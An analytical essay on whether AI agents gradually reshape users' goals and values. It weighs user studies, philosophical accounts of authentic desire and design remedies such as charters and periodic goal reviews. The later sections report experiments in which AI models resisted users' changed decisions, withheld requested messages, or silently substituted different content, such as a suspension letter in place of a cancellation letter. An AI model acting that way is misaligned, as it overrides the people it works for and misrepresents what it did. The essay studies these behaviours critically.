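The study's transcripts are not linked to the same user's earlier or later conversations. If Sharma and colleagues had classified Nadia's requests, they would probably have rated her first restaurant booking "none". They might have rated her request to plan every weekend "moderate", since it hands over a long series of decisions. A year after the booking, the agent would propose the half marathon and she would say she liked the idea. She would express no regret in any of these conversations, and no single conversation would show that her priorities had changed since the first.

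Even if the researchers could link a year of Nadia's conversations and see her priorities change, they would still need a comparison group of people without agents to tell whether the agent caused the change.

Rates per conversation also say little about how many people have ever had such a conversation. Suppose everyone has 500 conversations a year, and severe potential for reality distortion is equally likely in each one. The chance that a given person has at least one such conversation in the year is then

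1 − (1 − 0.00076)^500 ≈ 0.32

or nearly a third. But if all of these conversations came from a small group whose every chat was like this, they would involve only 0.076% of users. The true figure must be somewhere in between, and transcripts without a link to individuals can't show where.

Sharma and colleagues expect the effects of repeated distortion to compound, because someone who acts on values that aren't hers ends up in circumstances that reflect those values, which makes it harder to return to her own. They compare this to people who lose themselves in a relationship for decades. To test whether the effects compound, they recommend interviewing users, analysing several conversations by the same person, and running randomised trials.

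### Higher ratings and a rising trend

Sharma and colleagues studied more than 500,000 interactions that Claude's users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down over the year up to late 2025. They used rated interactions because Anthropic keeps this feedback for longer than ordinary conversations. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over the period, most sharply around June, but stayed below 10%.

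The rise doesn't show that individual users were handing over more, because different people give feedback in different months. As models improve, fewer people complain about basic failures, so conversations about personal troubles could make up more of the sample. Users may also have become more comfortable discussing such troubles. The researchers ruled out a shift towards riskier subjects as the explanation, because the rate also rose within those subjects. The rise roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but it was gradual, which suggests that the models were not the only cause.

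Users also gave more thumbs up than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for each of the three distortions. They may have been grateful for help with a hard decision, and the ratings don't show whether they would have preferred an answer that left more to them. Among conversations with actual distortion, users gave above-average ratings when they had come to believe something false, but far below-average ratings when the distortion concerned values or actions. The classifiers did detect some actual value distortion in this feedback, unlike in the December sample. The low ratings are unsurprising, since regret was one of the main signs the researchers used to identify such cases.

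Developers often train assistants with a preference model, which scores replies by how much people are likely to prefer them. If people prefer replies that make decisions for them, training could make those replies more common. Sharma and colleagues tested this with 360 invented conversations that invited such replies. They generated 32 replies to each and selected the one that Anthropic's preference model scored highest. This did not change the share of disempowering replies much, although the user ratings would suggest a larger increase.

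### Users who say they gained agency

People who use AI assistants every day often describe gaining agency rather than losing it. For *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), Beacock, Xu and colleagues studied 51 daily users in the United States, Germany and Singapore between April and July 2025. Participants kept video diaries and talked to the researchers for about two hours in the participants' homes or offices. Twelve had a follow-up interview. Google, which makes the Gemini assistant, funded the research.

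The most common experience was a stronger sense of being able to shape one's own life. The researchers sorted the gains into five kinds: completing tasks, thinking clearly, managing emotions, dealing with other people and handling institutions. Gains in handling institutions were the least common, but one father in Singapore said that learning about autism with AI let him judge the expertise of his son's clinicians. A German flight attendant credited AI with helping her become a DJ. An American business owner said AI had taken her from 60% of her potential to more than 80%. She kept using it even after a chatbot promised her an investor presentation and then, hours before the meeting, failed to deliver it.

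These reports don't rule out a loss of self-government, because Beacock and colleagues define agency as the ability to take meaningful action to shape the world, and that ability can grow while autonomy shrinks. Sharma and colleagues likewise say that acting effectively doesn't empower people if the values behind their actions are not their own.

Some participants were uneasy about their own use of AI. Travis, who used it to improve his data analysis, noticed that he wanted to ask a chatbot to do a simple sum and told himself that he was "getting dumb". Others worried about becoming dependent. Most planned to carry on as before because they felt the gains outweighed the risks.

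The interviews also suggest who is most open to influence. People with unpredictable lives and little money or support used AI in more sensitive areas and reported the largest gains. Angela, who had recently lost a parent and felt estranged from friends and family, relied on a chatbot for advice on grief, diet, work and men, and said her best friend "used to be my ChatGPT". People who had little confidence in their own judgment, or no clear idea of the future they wanted, deferred more to the AI. Lila, for example, kept revising emails with it because she assumed its writing was better than her own. Unsure people also shifted most in the Anthropic trial and on MovieLens. The same pattern therefore appears in three very different kinds of research, although 51 interviewees are too few to establish it.

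Most participants were very sceptical about AI's effects on society, so the gains they reported don't simply reflect enthusiasm for the technology. But the researchers recruited people who already used a chatbot every day, which excluded anyone who had given up on AI because it made them feel less capable. Beacock and colleagues also warn that a feeling of agency may not correspond to new skills or real changes in someone's circumstances. Some participants could point to results, such as a pay rise or a mended door, but the researchers had no comparison group to show whether AI caused them.

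The same event can look like a benefit in one kind of evidence and a distortion in the other. One participant, Sarah, linked her AI use to leaving an unfaithful boyfriend, which Beacock and colleagues list among the benefits users reported. Sharma and colleagues describe conversations in which an assistant declared a partner toxic and told the user to leave, and treat these as potential distortions of value judgment. Sarah may have acted on what she had long wanted, or she may have adopted a chatbot's standard for what to forgive. She would probably be pleased with the decision either way, and a transcript of one conversation might not show which happened.

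A friend might know what a person used to want. In each country, Beacock and colleagues interviewed four participants together with someone close to them, partly to find out where the two accounts differed. Researchers could put that question to both the person and a friend in similar interviews, held when the person starts using AI and again a year later.

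## When a changed goal is still the user's own

The argument's fifth premise is that goals a user adopts by accepting an agent's suggestions are not the user's own in a sense that matters. Philosophers have argued for more than fifty years about what makes a desire a person's own, and the premise is true on some of their accounts and false on others.

Two cases help to separate them. In one, Nadia gets the idea of running a half marathon from either a friend or her agent, and everything afterwards is the same. In the other, a coin toss decides which way the agent leans, as in the Anthropic trial with the analysts. If the coin lands heads, the agent favours running and proposes the race, and if it lands tails, the agent favours music and proposes a choir. Nadia would agree to either, and a year later she would sincerely say it was right for her.

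### Wanting the desire one acts on

*Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (Frankfurt, 1971) distinguishes wanting to do something from wanting to have a certain desire. For example, a doctor who treats addicts might want to crave a drug so he can understand his patients, without wanting to take it. A person may also want a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act, which Frankfurt calls a second-order volition. The unwilling addict mentioned earlier has one, because he wants to act on his desire to quit.

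On this account, the source of a desire does not matter. If Nadia wants her desire to run to be the one she acts on, the goal is hers, whether the desire came from a friend or from software.

But she may not have taken any view of it. Frankfurt uses "wanton" for someone who may reason well about how to satisfy his desires but doesn't care which of them moves him to act. He says adults can be more or less wanton. An agent is good at working out how to satisfy desires, and using one gives Nadia no particular occasion to examine her desire to run. Agency transfer might therefore leave people with goals they have never examined, rather than goals they reject.

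Endorsement is also an imperfect test. Gary Watson asked why a person's higher-order desires should be any more her own than her other desires. According to Peeters's *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, Frankfurt conceded that his early answer, a "decisive commitment", was "terribly obscure". Hyun's *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity* (1999) adds that higher-order desires may also come from manipulation. For example, an agent that got Nadia to like running could also have got her to like being a runner.

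A desire can also be a person's own even if she disapproves of it. *Desires and Beliefs* (2014) gives the example of an alcoholic who sincerely wishes that her desire to get drunk would not win. The desire can still be a central part of who she is.

### Accepting how the desire arose

According to Weimer's *Autonomy and History* (2014), theorists of autonomy commonly hold that a desire is autonomous only if it has the right sort of history. John Christman gave an influential version of this view in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991). He argues that a person can be conditioned so thoroughly that all her desires fit together even though they all come from her brainwashers, so how they fit together now can't settle whether they are hers.

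Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes Christman's conditions. In plainer words, a desire is autonomous if:

1. the person did not resist its development when she attended to that process, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it;
2. her lack of resistance did not depend on anything that inhibits self-reflection;
3. her reflection is at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

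Christman's test can give different results for the friend and the agent, because Nadia would be looking at two different histories. In one, a friend who runs asked her to come along. In the other, her agent proposed the race based on runs it had scheduled itself. Some people wouldn't mind the second history. Others would feel steered toward the goal, and for them it fails the test even if they enjoy running.

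The answer can also depend on whether we consider each suggestion separately or the whole year together. Nadia would probably have accepted each suggestion if she had stopped to think about it, but she might have resisted the whole year of changes if she had seen it laid out. Christman's wording concerns the development of the desire, which suggests considering the whole year. Few people can recall a year of small suggestions without a record.

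Christman addresses a similar difficulty, that some motives are hidden from people until they have therapy. He accepts that in those cases therapy is necessary for autonomy. By the same reasoning, if Nadia can see how her goal arose only by reading the agent's log, her autonomy over that goal depends on having the log. The log would also have to show what the agent never suggested.

Christman, in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, raises the worry that this account seems to assume more self-knowledge than most people can achieve. He later argued that a person need not identify with a desire for it to be their own, as long as they are not alienated, or estranged, from it. Quante (2013) criticises this change in *Autonomous by Default*. On Christman's later version, Nadia's half marathon is hers unless reflecting on it and its history would leave her feeling estranged from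 it.

### Wants that shrink, values that narrow, values not yet held

Three other accounts describe particular ways of coming to want something. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster discusses the fox in the fable, who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls this an adaptive preference, meaning that a person's wants shrink to fit what is available, by a process she doesn't notice or control. Deliberately training oneself to want less doesn't count.

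The half marathon is a new want, so Elster's account is of little help in deciding whether it came from a friend or from the agent. The account applies more to wants Nadia has lost. If her agent rarely proposes visiting her parents and she gradually stops missing them, her wants have narrowed to what the agent suggests. Her case only loosely resembles the fox's, since she could have visited them at any time. One way to check would be to have the agent include visits in its suggestions for a few months and see whether she wants to go again.

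*Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes how a person's values can narrow. Value capture happens when someone whose values are rich and subtle, or becoming so, enters a setting that offers simplified versions of them, usually with numbers attached, and those versions come to dominate her reasoning. A relative of Nguyen's went on holiday in Europe with two friends who wore Fitbits, which count steps. The friends refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and cancelled dinners when they were short of the day's target. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided that steps mattered more than opera or dinner.

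His account would apply to Nadia if she began running to feel well and see the river, but now cares only about her finishing time. A friend could also cause this change, but an agent is more likely to track her times. Nguyen thinks people are vulnerable to simple values because they are easier to reason with in private and to justify to others, and because ready-made ones save a person the "painful process of value deliberation".

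*Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon* (Lang, 2025) summarises the philosopher Agnes Callard's account of aspiration. An aspirant, by contrast, is trying to acquire a value she can't yet fully appreciate. Someone who takes a music class to learn to love music can't give a music lover's reasons. She acts on reasons she only partly grasps and expects to understand later. Other people can help her, but Callard says the change itself is "not work someone can do for or to you".

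Nadia's agent could have started her on an aspiration just as a friend could. On Callard's view, it matters whether she is trying to find out what is good about running or only following the calendar. This account also allows for more early uncertainty than Frankfurt's, since an aspirant can't yet approve wholeheartedly of a desire she is still trying to acquire.

| Account | Race proposed by a friend or by the agent | Race or choir, settled by a coin |
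|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | No difference | Hers either way, if she approves of being moved by the desire |
| Acceptance of the history | Can differ, because she may object to one history and not the other | Hers unless seeing how the lean worked would have made her resist |
| Adaptive preference | No difference for the race, but ask what she no longer wants | Doubtful if she lost an interest in singing because nobody offered it |
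| Value capture | No difference in principle, though an agent may keep score more | Irrelevant, unless one option came as a number |
| Aspiration | No difference, if she does the work of coming to value it | Irrelevant, since aspirations can begin by accident |

The accounts differ most over someone who is captured and happy about it. A runner who lives for her finishing time, and approves of living for it, has no inner conflict, so she passes Frankfurt's test. Nguyen would say her values have become poorer, though he accepts that captured people can be wholehearted. Callard's aspirant, by contrast, is often torn between an old outlook and a new one while her values grow richer.

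### What the coin shows

If a coin flip could have reversed Nadia's goal and she would have approved of either result, her approval did not determine which goal she ended up with. It is therefore weak evidence that she chose the goal for its merits. A stronger claim would be that a goal is a person's own only if she would have reached it whichever way the coin landed.

A goal can be a person's own even if someone else influenced it. People become geologists because of one good teacher and move to Leeds because of a flatmate. If such influence meant that a goal was not a person's own, almost nobody would have goals of their own, and most careers and marriages would not count as people's own choices.

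Frankfurt has a better one. He says that a person exercises freedom of the will in bringing her will into line with the desires she wants to act on, and that she lacks this freedom if the match is "only a happy chance" (quoted on a Pomona College philosophy page). The philosopher T. M. Scanlon explains this with the willing addict, who takes the drug freely but lacks free will, because the same desire would move him whatever he thought of it. Nadia's coin decided which goal she started with. She is like the addict if she would keep running even after she came to disapprove of it. If she would stop, her approval affects whether she keeps the goal, even though it did not choose the goal.

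The coin matters less in what Lang, following Ruth Chang, calls a hard choice, where no option is better overall and the person has to settle it by committing to one. If the choice between the race and the choir is hard in this sense, Nadia could reasonably toss a coin herself. But a person's own decision also counts most in hard choices, and the agent's lean may have replaced Nadia's decision.

An agent's lean also repeats more often than an ordinary accident does. If ten friends each push Nadia one unit towards or away from exercise at random, their average push will typically be about 0.3 units (1/√10), because the pushes partly cancel out. One agent with a fixed lean pushes a full unit in the same direction every week. Real friends share habits and opinions, so their pushes would cancel out less.

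### When a value changes in one part of life

Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, apply these ideas to AI systems that support decisions. They divide a person's autonomy within a particular field, such as medical diagnosis, into competence and authenticity, which requires that the values driving her be her own. They don't worry about every loss of skill, since a programmer who can no longer write code unaided may be better at producing software overall. They think losing control of one's values is more serious.

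Buijsman and colleagues criticise accounts that require only that a person's motives and values fit together when she decides, because this assumes that she formed those values authentically. Philosophers disagree about what makes a change of values authentic, so Buijsman and colleagues propose one basic condition, that the person should be able, at least in principle, to become aware of the change. Otherwise, she can't judge whether it fits her practical identity, the central commitments that shape how she sees the world and acts.

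Buijsman and colleagues offer suggestive evidence that people take on values without noticing. In an experiment by Vicente and Matute, people who classified medical images with help from a biased AI went on making more errors than others after the researchers took the AI away. This was a bias in judging images rather than a change in what people care about, and the researchers tested it with only one further task. Jakesch and colleagues' experiment with an opinionated writing assistant is closer to a test of changing values. Only 10% of participants noticed the assistant's bias when it agreed with them, and 30% when it disagreed. Buijsman and colleagues postulate from this evidence that unnoticed shifts build up over time.

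If such shifts build up, they would be harder to reverse than a lost skill. A doctor who has lost a skill can practise without the software, but someone whose values have changed would have to choose between two inconsistent sets of values, using judgment that the change has already affected. Buijsman and colleagues think that people outside the West may be most exposed, because the values in leading language models are largely Western.

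A workable awareness condition might require that Nadia could discover the change with modest effort, before it becomes hard to go back. If she only has to be able to notice it "in principle", the condition is easy to meet, since she could find an old diary and see that she used to care more about her friends. Requiring her to notice at the time is too strict, because, as Lang points out, values often shift so gradually that people don't notice until a conflict makes them, and he counts such changes as genuine.

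Buijsman and colleagues suggest two protections. One is "positive friction", meaning small obstacles that make a person stop and reflect, though they say its effects need more testing. The other is a system that adapts to each user's values, so that users don't have to adapt to the system's. The designer of such a system has to decide whether it should adapt to the values a user has now or the ones she hopes to have.

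### Holding a person to her values or following them

Lang calls this the Anchoring Problem. He imagines a personalised adviser that keeps one model of the user as she is and another of the person she wants to be, and gives advice that should narrow the gap. Suppose that a user who aspires to be vegetarian asks whether to eat a meat dish that her host has cooked. The adviser reminds her of her aspiration, and she replies that she no longer holds it. Lang sees three possible explanations:

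- the adviser's models of her were wrong;
- she has really changed her mind;
- she still holds the value and is making excuses, or doesn't know her own mind.

An adviser that always "drops anchor" would hold a user to values she has outgrown, while one that always "chases the horizon" would accept any excuse for changing them. Formal models of changing preferences are attempts to settle the same choice between earlier and later selves with a rule. Lang instead proposes a conversation, which he calls co-reasoning.

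The adviser asks the user whether she ever held the value, how she felt about its suggestion and why the value no longer seems right. She doesn't have to defend her new value, only her claim that she has changed. The adviser should ask for more explanation when a change is sudden, large and has little reason behind it. Guilt suggests a lapse, while a feeling of distance from the old value suggests real change. If the answer is still unclear, the adviser should wait before it updates its models.

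Lang thinks the adviser should by default support the outlook that the user endorses when she deliberates, but he allows exceptions. Huckleberry Finn, for example, helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is wrong, and an adviser that supported Huck's considered view would have told him to turn Jim in.

Lang designed these rules for open disagreements between a user and her adviser, but Nadia never disagreed with hers. Each change that year was small and came with a reason, so each would have met the lowest burden of proof, and the overall change might never have come up for discussion. Some of the evidence that she values running also comes from runs the agent arranged.

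Lang calls the underlying risk the Interference Problem. A user may accept an adviser's claim about her because she thinks the adviser knows her better than she knows herself, and accepting the claim may make it true. He considers the risk greatest for people who consult an adviser constantly, trust it readily and have few others to talk to. He replies that some influence is unavoidable, that advertisers and families already influence people, and that advisers should be restrained unless the user asks otherwise. This may justify having such advisers, but it doesn't help distinguish the values a user already had from those the adviser gave her.

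### Nobody forms goals alone

The most obvious objection to the premise is that people always get their goals from others. Christman himself writes that "no person is self-made", and there is a large literature on how autonomy depends on relationships. Baumann (2008) argues that a theory of autonomy should describe a valuable condition that is also useful in moral, political and legal debate. A standard that nearly every human goal fails would not describe such a condition.

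A goal's origin alone therefore can't show that it isn't the user's own. If Koralus's worry about where priorities originate means that a borrowed goal is never one's own, it applies to goals people get from friends, parents and novels as much as to those they get from software.

People already distinguish a teacher from a cult leader, though both change what others want, so the objection doesn't show that all influence is alike. Nadia's friend has motives that she can guess at, will run beside her, and will hear about it if the race was a bad idea. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, warn that fluent conversation leads people to treat AI systems as they would a friend or trusted expert, perhaps even when they know they are talking to a program. So Nadia may have given the agent's proposal the weight she would give to one from somebody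 who cares about her. If she would have resisted the proposal without that mistake, then on Christman's account the friend and the agent do differ. The objection largely succeeds for a user who sees the agent as a fallible planning program with leanings of its own, because she doesn't make that mistake.

### People may choose to defer

Some people would happily let an agent set some of their goals. Frankfurt mentions a man who admires someone so much that he wants to be moved by whatever moves that person, without knowing what it is. Christman argues that for any process that supposedly destroys autonomy, one can imagine a person who autonomously wants her choices made that way, and who therefore still governs herself, though by unusual means. A scientist who cares about her research and not about her weekends might reasonably let an agent plan her weekends and set her goals for them.

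But the argument concerns people who never decided to hand over their goals. When Nadia asked for planned weekends, she did not consent to having anyone rank her parents against her savings, particularly since she had no idea that this was part of the job.

Chosen deference also needs some continued review. Nguyen doesn't count it as value capture when people use outside values as shortcuts under "full reflective control", selecting, monitoring and adapting them in the light of their own richer values. This standard is demanding, and delegation tends to erode the habits needed to meet it. A decision to defer made in the first March is also better evidence of what Nadia wants than the same decision made a year later, when the agent may have influenced it.

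Lang would set a firmer limit than Christman. John Stuart Mill held that freedom can't include selling oneself into slavery, and Lang similarly argues that a person can't coherently use a personalised adviser to submit to its dictates, because her own perspective would no longer count. Christman's view seems the better fit for limited and reversible deference, such as the scientist's, while Lang's limit is more persuasive when someone hands over every part of her life.

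### The new goal may be better for the person

Nadia may be healthier and happier as a runner, but that would not by itself make running her own goal. A goal can benefit someone without being her own, as when a parent forces a child to learn to swim, and a person can own a desire that harms her, as the alcoholic does.

People tend to confuse whether a goal is good with whether it is the person's own. The Experimental Philosophy Blog describes experiments about a person who rejects one of their own desires. Participants say that the desire isn't part of the person's true self if it is to do something bad, but tend to say that it is if it is to do something good. An onlooker might therefore say that an AI agent helped Nadia find herself through running, but that it had manipulated her if the same year of suggestions had led to gambling. To judge fairly whether a goal is someone's own, it helps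 to imagine the same process leading to a goal one dislikes.

Nadia would also have agreed to the choir, so her agreement doesn't show that running was better for her. Evidence for that has to come from elsewhere, such as her health or the standards she held before she started using the agent. The objection succeeds if, for example, she had wanted for years to be fitter, because the race then serves that wish and it hardly matters whose idea it was.

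The case for calling the new goal her own is weaker if running is better only by standards she picked up along the way. Even then, Callard's account gives a reason not to dismiss it, since all people who learn to love music end up judging by standards they didn't have at the start. She worked to understand the new value and could have given up, which counts in her favour.

### Versions of the premise that survive

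A goal can still be the user's own even if an agent proposed it, or if a coin toss could have led her to a different one. If the premise denies this, it is false.

A goal is plausibly not the user's own if she would reject it on reflection, although an alcoholic's desire to drink may be his own even if he would reject it. This test covers few of the cases that concern agency transfer, however, because people whose priorities have gradually changed will mostly approve of their new ones.

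Three narrower versions of this claim are easier to defend. First, a goal is not fully the user's own if she would have resisted the way it arose had she been able to see it. Second, it is not fully her own if its history is so hidden from her that she can't judge it, although she could learn that history later. Third, she has lost something that matters if a simple target has replaced a richer value without her deciding that it should, even if she is content with the target. Each version could apply to some of a person's goals and not to others.

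Showing people the history of a goal and asking whether they still want it would only partly test the first of these. Christman warns that conditioning can be so strong that a person still identifies with a desire after she learns where it came from. Researchers could reduce this problem by asking people, before they first use an agent, which kinds of influence they would object to, and comparing the answers with what later happened. This would give the earlier self some authority over the later one, so a mismatch would be a reason to ask the person about it, not proof that the goal isn't hers.

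With the premise narrowed in this way, the argument shows only that people who keep delegating may end up with some goals whose history they would reject or have never been in a position to judge. It no longer shows that they end up with goals that are not their own. How many such goals a typical user has is unknown, because none of the studies of recommenders, assistants or agents asked people how they came by their goals.

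## What developers and regulators can do to leave goals with the user

Koralus describes a dilemma between losing effectiveness and losing self-government. Developers therefore have to make an agent useful without letting it set its user's priorities. One tempting answer is for the agent to nudge people towards whatever is good for them. A nudge changes what people do without removing any options, as when an employer enrols staff in a pension plan unless they opt out.

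Koralus thinks AI would turn nudging into a threat to self-government. A workplace pension default covers one decision and is the same for all staff, so they can discuss it and complain. An agent could nudge each user differently in almost every decision, leaving its users no shared experience to complain about. People also discover some of their values by making decisions, so an agent involved in most of their decisions could shape the standards they use to judge it.

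### An assistant modelled on a tutor

Koralus would model assistants on a good philosophy tutor, who raises the questions that matter and leaves the student to answer them. He argues that when a question changes someone's mind, the new view can still be her own, no matter who asked. Suppose she believes that knowledge is justified true belief. Someone asks whether she would know it was noon if her watch showed the right time only because, unknown to her, it had stopped at twelve. Most people say no and use their own judgment to revise their definition.

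He calls the aim "erotetic equilibrium", from the Greek for questioning. A person has reached it when considering further relevant questions would not change her judgment. In his example, a man in a hurry orders fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby, and he would order the same after long reflection. If the app shows him a large banner about the most popular dish, he may order that for fear of missing out, a reason he would not stand by later. The tutor's question also influences people, but unlike the banner, it helps them reach a view that lasts.

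An agent built this way could still have suggested the half marathon to Nadia. It would also have asked what she was willing to give up for the training and whether she would want to race if the Sunday runs had never been in her calendar.

Koralus warns that unlimited questioning leads to doubt and paralysis, so his assistant would raise only the questions that matter for a decision. Someone enjoying dinner with friends, for example, needn't ask whether there is a better dinner elsewhere. Koralus doesn't estimate how much time the questions would take. As a rough illustration, two minutes of questions on each of ten requests a week would take about 17 hours a year, while a five-minute conversation about goals once a month would take one hour. An hour a year seems reasonable, which is an argument for asking people about their goals but not about tasks such as restaurant bookings.

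An agent can also steer users through its choice of questions. Koralus accepts that a tutor's opinion guides which questions she raises, even if the student never finds out what that opinion is. An agent that often asked about fitness and seldom about family would be controlling Nadia's agenda. As part of his answer, Koralus proposes that users own and configure their assistants and choose among competing suppliers, so that they don't all face the same questions. His paper doesn't test this design.

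### Asking about aims before acting

More simply, the agent can ask about conflicting aims before it makes a plan. When Nadia asked it to plan her weekends, it could have asked whether her parents or her savings should come first. This addresses the first premise, that requests leave gaps, by letting the user fill them. It works best when she already has an answer. If she doesn't, the agent should accept "I don't know" and leave some weekends empty.

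Any pause has drawbacks, and Yang (2026) measured one in *When History Overrides Intent*. Participants told an assistant to write a letter cancelling an investment. When it wrote the letter straight away, 88.3% sent it, compared with 60.7% when it first asked whether they wanted to hear its view or go ahead. Some of those who didn't send it may have been right to reconsider. But the question would annoy a user who had already decided, and Yang recommends such pauses only for decisions important enough to justify them.

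It may also matter who starts the conversation. In *Agency Over Time*, Sarraf and Iden (2026) describe a design for a four-week experiment that varies whether the user or the AI system initiates the AI's help with a consulting task, and how much control users have over the system. They expect people to feel more agency when they start the interaction themselves, and expect control over the system to reduce the loss of agency when the AI starts it. The experiment has no results yet, and it would measure how much agency people feel, which was a poor guide to influence in the Anthropic trial.

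### Showing alternatives and the agent's lean

An agent could present each new goal alongside others and say which one it favours. Nadia's agent might have offered the race, a choir and a monthly visit to her parents, explained that it favoured the race because of her Sunday runs, and disclosed that it had scheduled those runs itself. She would then be less likely to accept a goal just because it was the only one offered, which addresses the second premise. The longer list would also keep other options in view, which bears on the third premise.

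Disclosure alone may do little. In Williams-Ceci's experiments, warning people that a writing assistant was biased did not reduce its effect on their attitudes. Having agents present alternatives seems more promising, because the analysts in the Anthropic trial mostly heard the case for one side, but that trial did not test an agent that argued for both.

An agent may also be unable to report accurately which goals it favors, since the pattern shows up only across many suggestions. Developers could measure it by sending the agent the same vague request, such as to plan an empty Saturday, on behalf of a thousand invented users and counting what it proposes. If it proposed exercise for 70% of the Saturdays, the developer could publish that figure or correct the bias. A user can't measure this herself because she sees only the suggestions made to her.

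### Reviewing standing goals

Standing requests such as "plan all my weekends" could expire every three months. Before renewing one, the agent would show the user:

- her original instruction, in her own words;
- the ranking of her aims that it had inferred since;
- the goals that began as its suggestions;
- the kinds of activity it had never proposed.

She would then write the next instruction herself, without suggested text to accept. This gives her practice in setting goals and a regular chance to take them back, which becomes harder with time under the fourth premise. She can also see how a goal arose, which matters to anyone who judges whether a goal is hers by its history.

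The earlier model of small influences gives a rough idea of how much reviews could achieve. With no pull back towards her original priorities, weekly suggestions moved the user 93% of the way to the agent's lean in a year. If she looked at the record four times a year and undid half of the shift so far each time, she would end the year about 33% of the way there. The improvement depends entirely on her undoing half. If she judges the record by her new priorities, she may approve of everything and undo nothing.

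The best time to ask Nadia what she wants from her weekends is before the agent plans any, so that she has an early record to compare her later goals with. The record shouldn't bind her, since she may have good reasons to change her mind. None of the trials described in earlier sections included reviews of this kind.

### The Agent Charter and Reflective Escrow

Schrage's 2026 MIT working paper, *Whose Ally Is 'Your' Agent?*, starts from the economist Thomas Schelling's idea that a person contains several selves with competing wishes. A dieter wants one thing when buying ice cream and another when eating it at midnight. An agent that obeys whoever is typing will carry out the midnight self's wishes, even though nobody decided that it should. Schrage's example is a chief financial officer who approves sixteen of seventeen recommendations after midnight because she wants to go to bed.

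His first remedy is an Agent Charter, a standing instruction on what the agent should do, what it should question and when it needs permission. Under his sample charter for the financial officer, the agent handles routine actions alone. If she asks for something that conflicts with an earlier commitment, it shows her the conflict. She then has to identify what has changed: an assumption, a criterion for success, a constraint or a trade-off. If nothing has changed, the agent tells her so. She can still change her mind, because the charter's aim is "not perfect consistency with my past decisions".

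Under Schrage's Reflective Escrow, the agent finishes the work but holds it back until the user submits a revised request that changes one of the same four things. A rewording doesn't count. He would use it only for consequential conflicts, and most actions would go ahead as usual. But a user whose first request was right would have to invent a change to get her work. The charter handles this case better because she can say that nothing has changed.

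The agent's records would also supply measurements:

- **Revision distance** is how far the user moved from the AI's first response.
- **Deference rate** is how often she left its recommendations unchanged, which for the financial officer was 94%.
- **Commitment drift** is the gap between the recorded plan and what happened.
- **Net drift** compares the AI's first suggestion with the final outcome, and so catches a plan that the user revised heavily but that slid back to where the AI began.

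Schrage warns that these numbers are only indirect signals of agency. A 94% deference rate could mean that an expert trusts a good agent or that she has stopped paying attention. In Nadia's case, the more serious problem is who wrote the plan. Because she followed her training schedule closely, her commitment drift would be near zero however far her aims had moved.

A charter protects only the aims that a user thinks to write down. If Nadia had told the agent in the first March to keep one weekend a month free for her parents, it would have had to tell her when a training plan conflicted with that. Schrage also expects that many people won't want to examine themselves this way, and that agents that simply carry out tasks may win the market. He would reserve charters for strategic decisions, professional judgment and long-term commitments. He reports no trial of the design. He predicts that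 people who use agents to avoid deliberating will still report rising satisfaction and productivity.

### Letting users change direction

A record of past goals can also make an AI agent resist a user who has changed her mind. Yang gave six AI models a conversation in which an executive discussed having removed an employee. After ten rounds, the executive asked for a message that reversed the position they had reached, such as an offer to reinstate him. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the message in 4 of 45 runs and GPT-5.5 in all 45. Five of the models also received the same requests without the earlier conversation and wrote the message every time, so the history caused the resistance.

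Of the 197 messages the models wrote, 71 contained changes the executive hadn't asked for, mostly apologies or softer language. In a second scenario, a founder decided to keep her company private and asked for an email telling the board. The models wrote that email in only 9 of 90 replies. In 45 they withheld it, and in 36 they wrote one announcing a pause or delay in going public instead.

Yang then tested how people respond to such replies. With an assistant's help, 360 participants had written a letter promoting an investment, and they later told the assistant to cancel the investment. The assistant's replies were scripted.

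| Assistant's response to the instruction | Sent any letter | Sent a letter that cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the cancellation | 88.3% | 88.3% |
| Asks whether they want its view first | 60.7% | 60.7% |
| Openly resists, citing their shared history | 59.6% | 59.6% |
| Questions the decision without citing that history | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| Questions the decision using their own earlier reason | 46.8% | 46.8% |
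| Writes a letter that only suspends the investment | 86.7% | 11.7% |

In the last group, 75% (45 people) sent the assistant's substitute, and 11 of them said afterwards that they still wanted to cancel. This interference was the most effective and the least noticed, since people in this group rated the assistant as no more inclined to question their decision than the obedient one.

The size of the effect may not carry over to real decisions. Participants couldn't edit the letter, and the decision to cancel came from the scenario. Even when the assistant obeyed, 43.3% ended up preferring suspension, so many of them had no firm intention to cancel. Someone cancelling her own investment would probably read the letter more closely.

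If Nadia decided to give up running, the agent might still give her a plan with "light training" in it, because it would treat a year of runs it had arranged as evidence of who she is.

Yang's remedy appears to conflict with Schrage's. Yang holds that a permissible current instruction should prevail over an earlier profile, while Schrage's charter bars the agent from treating the latest instruction as automatically superior. The two are compatible if the agent holds the user to an earlier instruction only when she has authorised it to. Yang cites a programmer who told an assistant not to write complete code because he wanted to learn. When he later asked for complete code, it refused, and he was delighted. An agent may therefore remind a user of a rule she set, but it shouldn't invent one from her past behaviour or carry out a different decision from the one she made. A charter should also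 expire, or what Nadia wanted in the first March could keep overruling what she wants in the later one.

### Scoring assistants on six kinds of support

Developers need a way to check whether their products leave decisions with users. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HUMANAGENCYBENCH*, scored 20 assistants on six dimensions. For each one, the process was:

1. An AI model, GPT-4.1, wrote 3,000 messages that a user might send, working from examples by the researchers.
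2. GPT-4.1 also rated the messages. Software kept the best 2,000 and picked 500 varied ones from them.
3. Each assistant replied once to each of the 500.
4. Another model, o3, started each reply at 10 points and deducted points for listed faults.

In one test, a student asked for help understanding a statistical result but didn't want it explained directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggested an experiment and kept all 10 points, while Claude 3 Haiku explained the answer and scored zero.

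| Dimension | What the simulated user does | What scores well | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | Asking for it | 12.8% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an unusual value ahead of, say, money | Helping her act on that value | 41.6% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false claim in a long message | Pointing it out | 30.7% |
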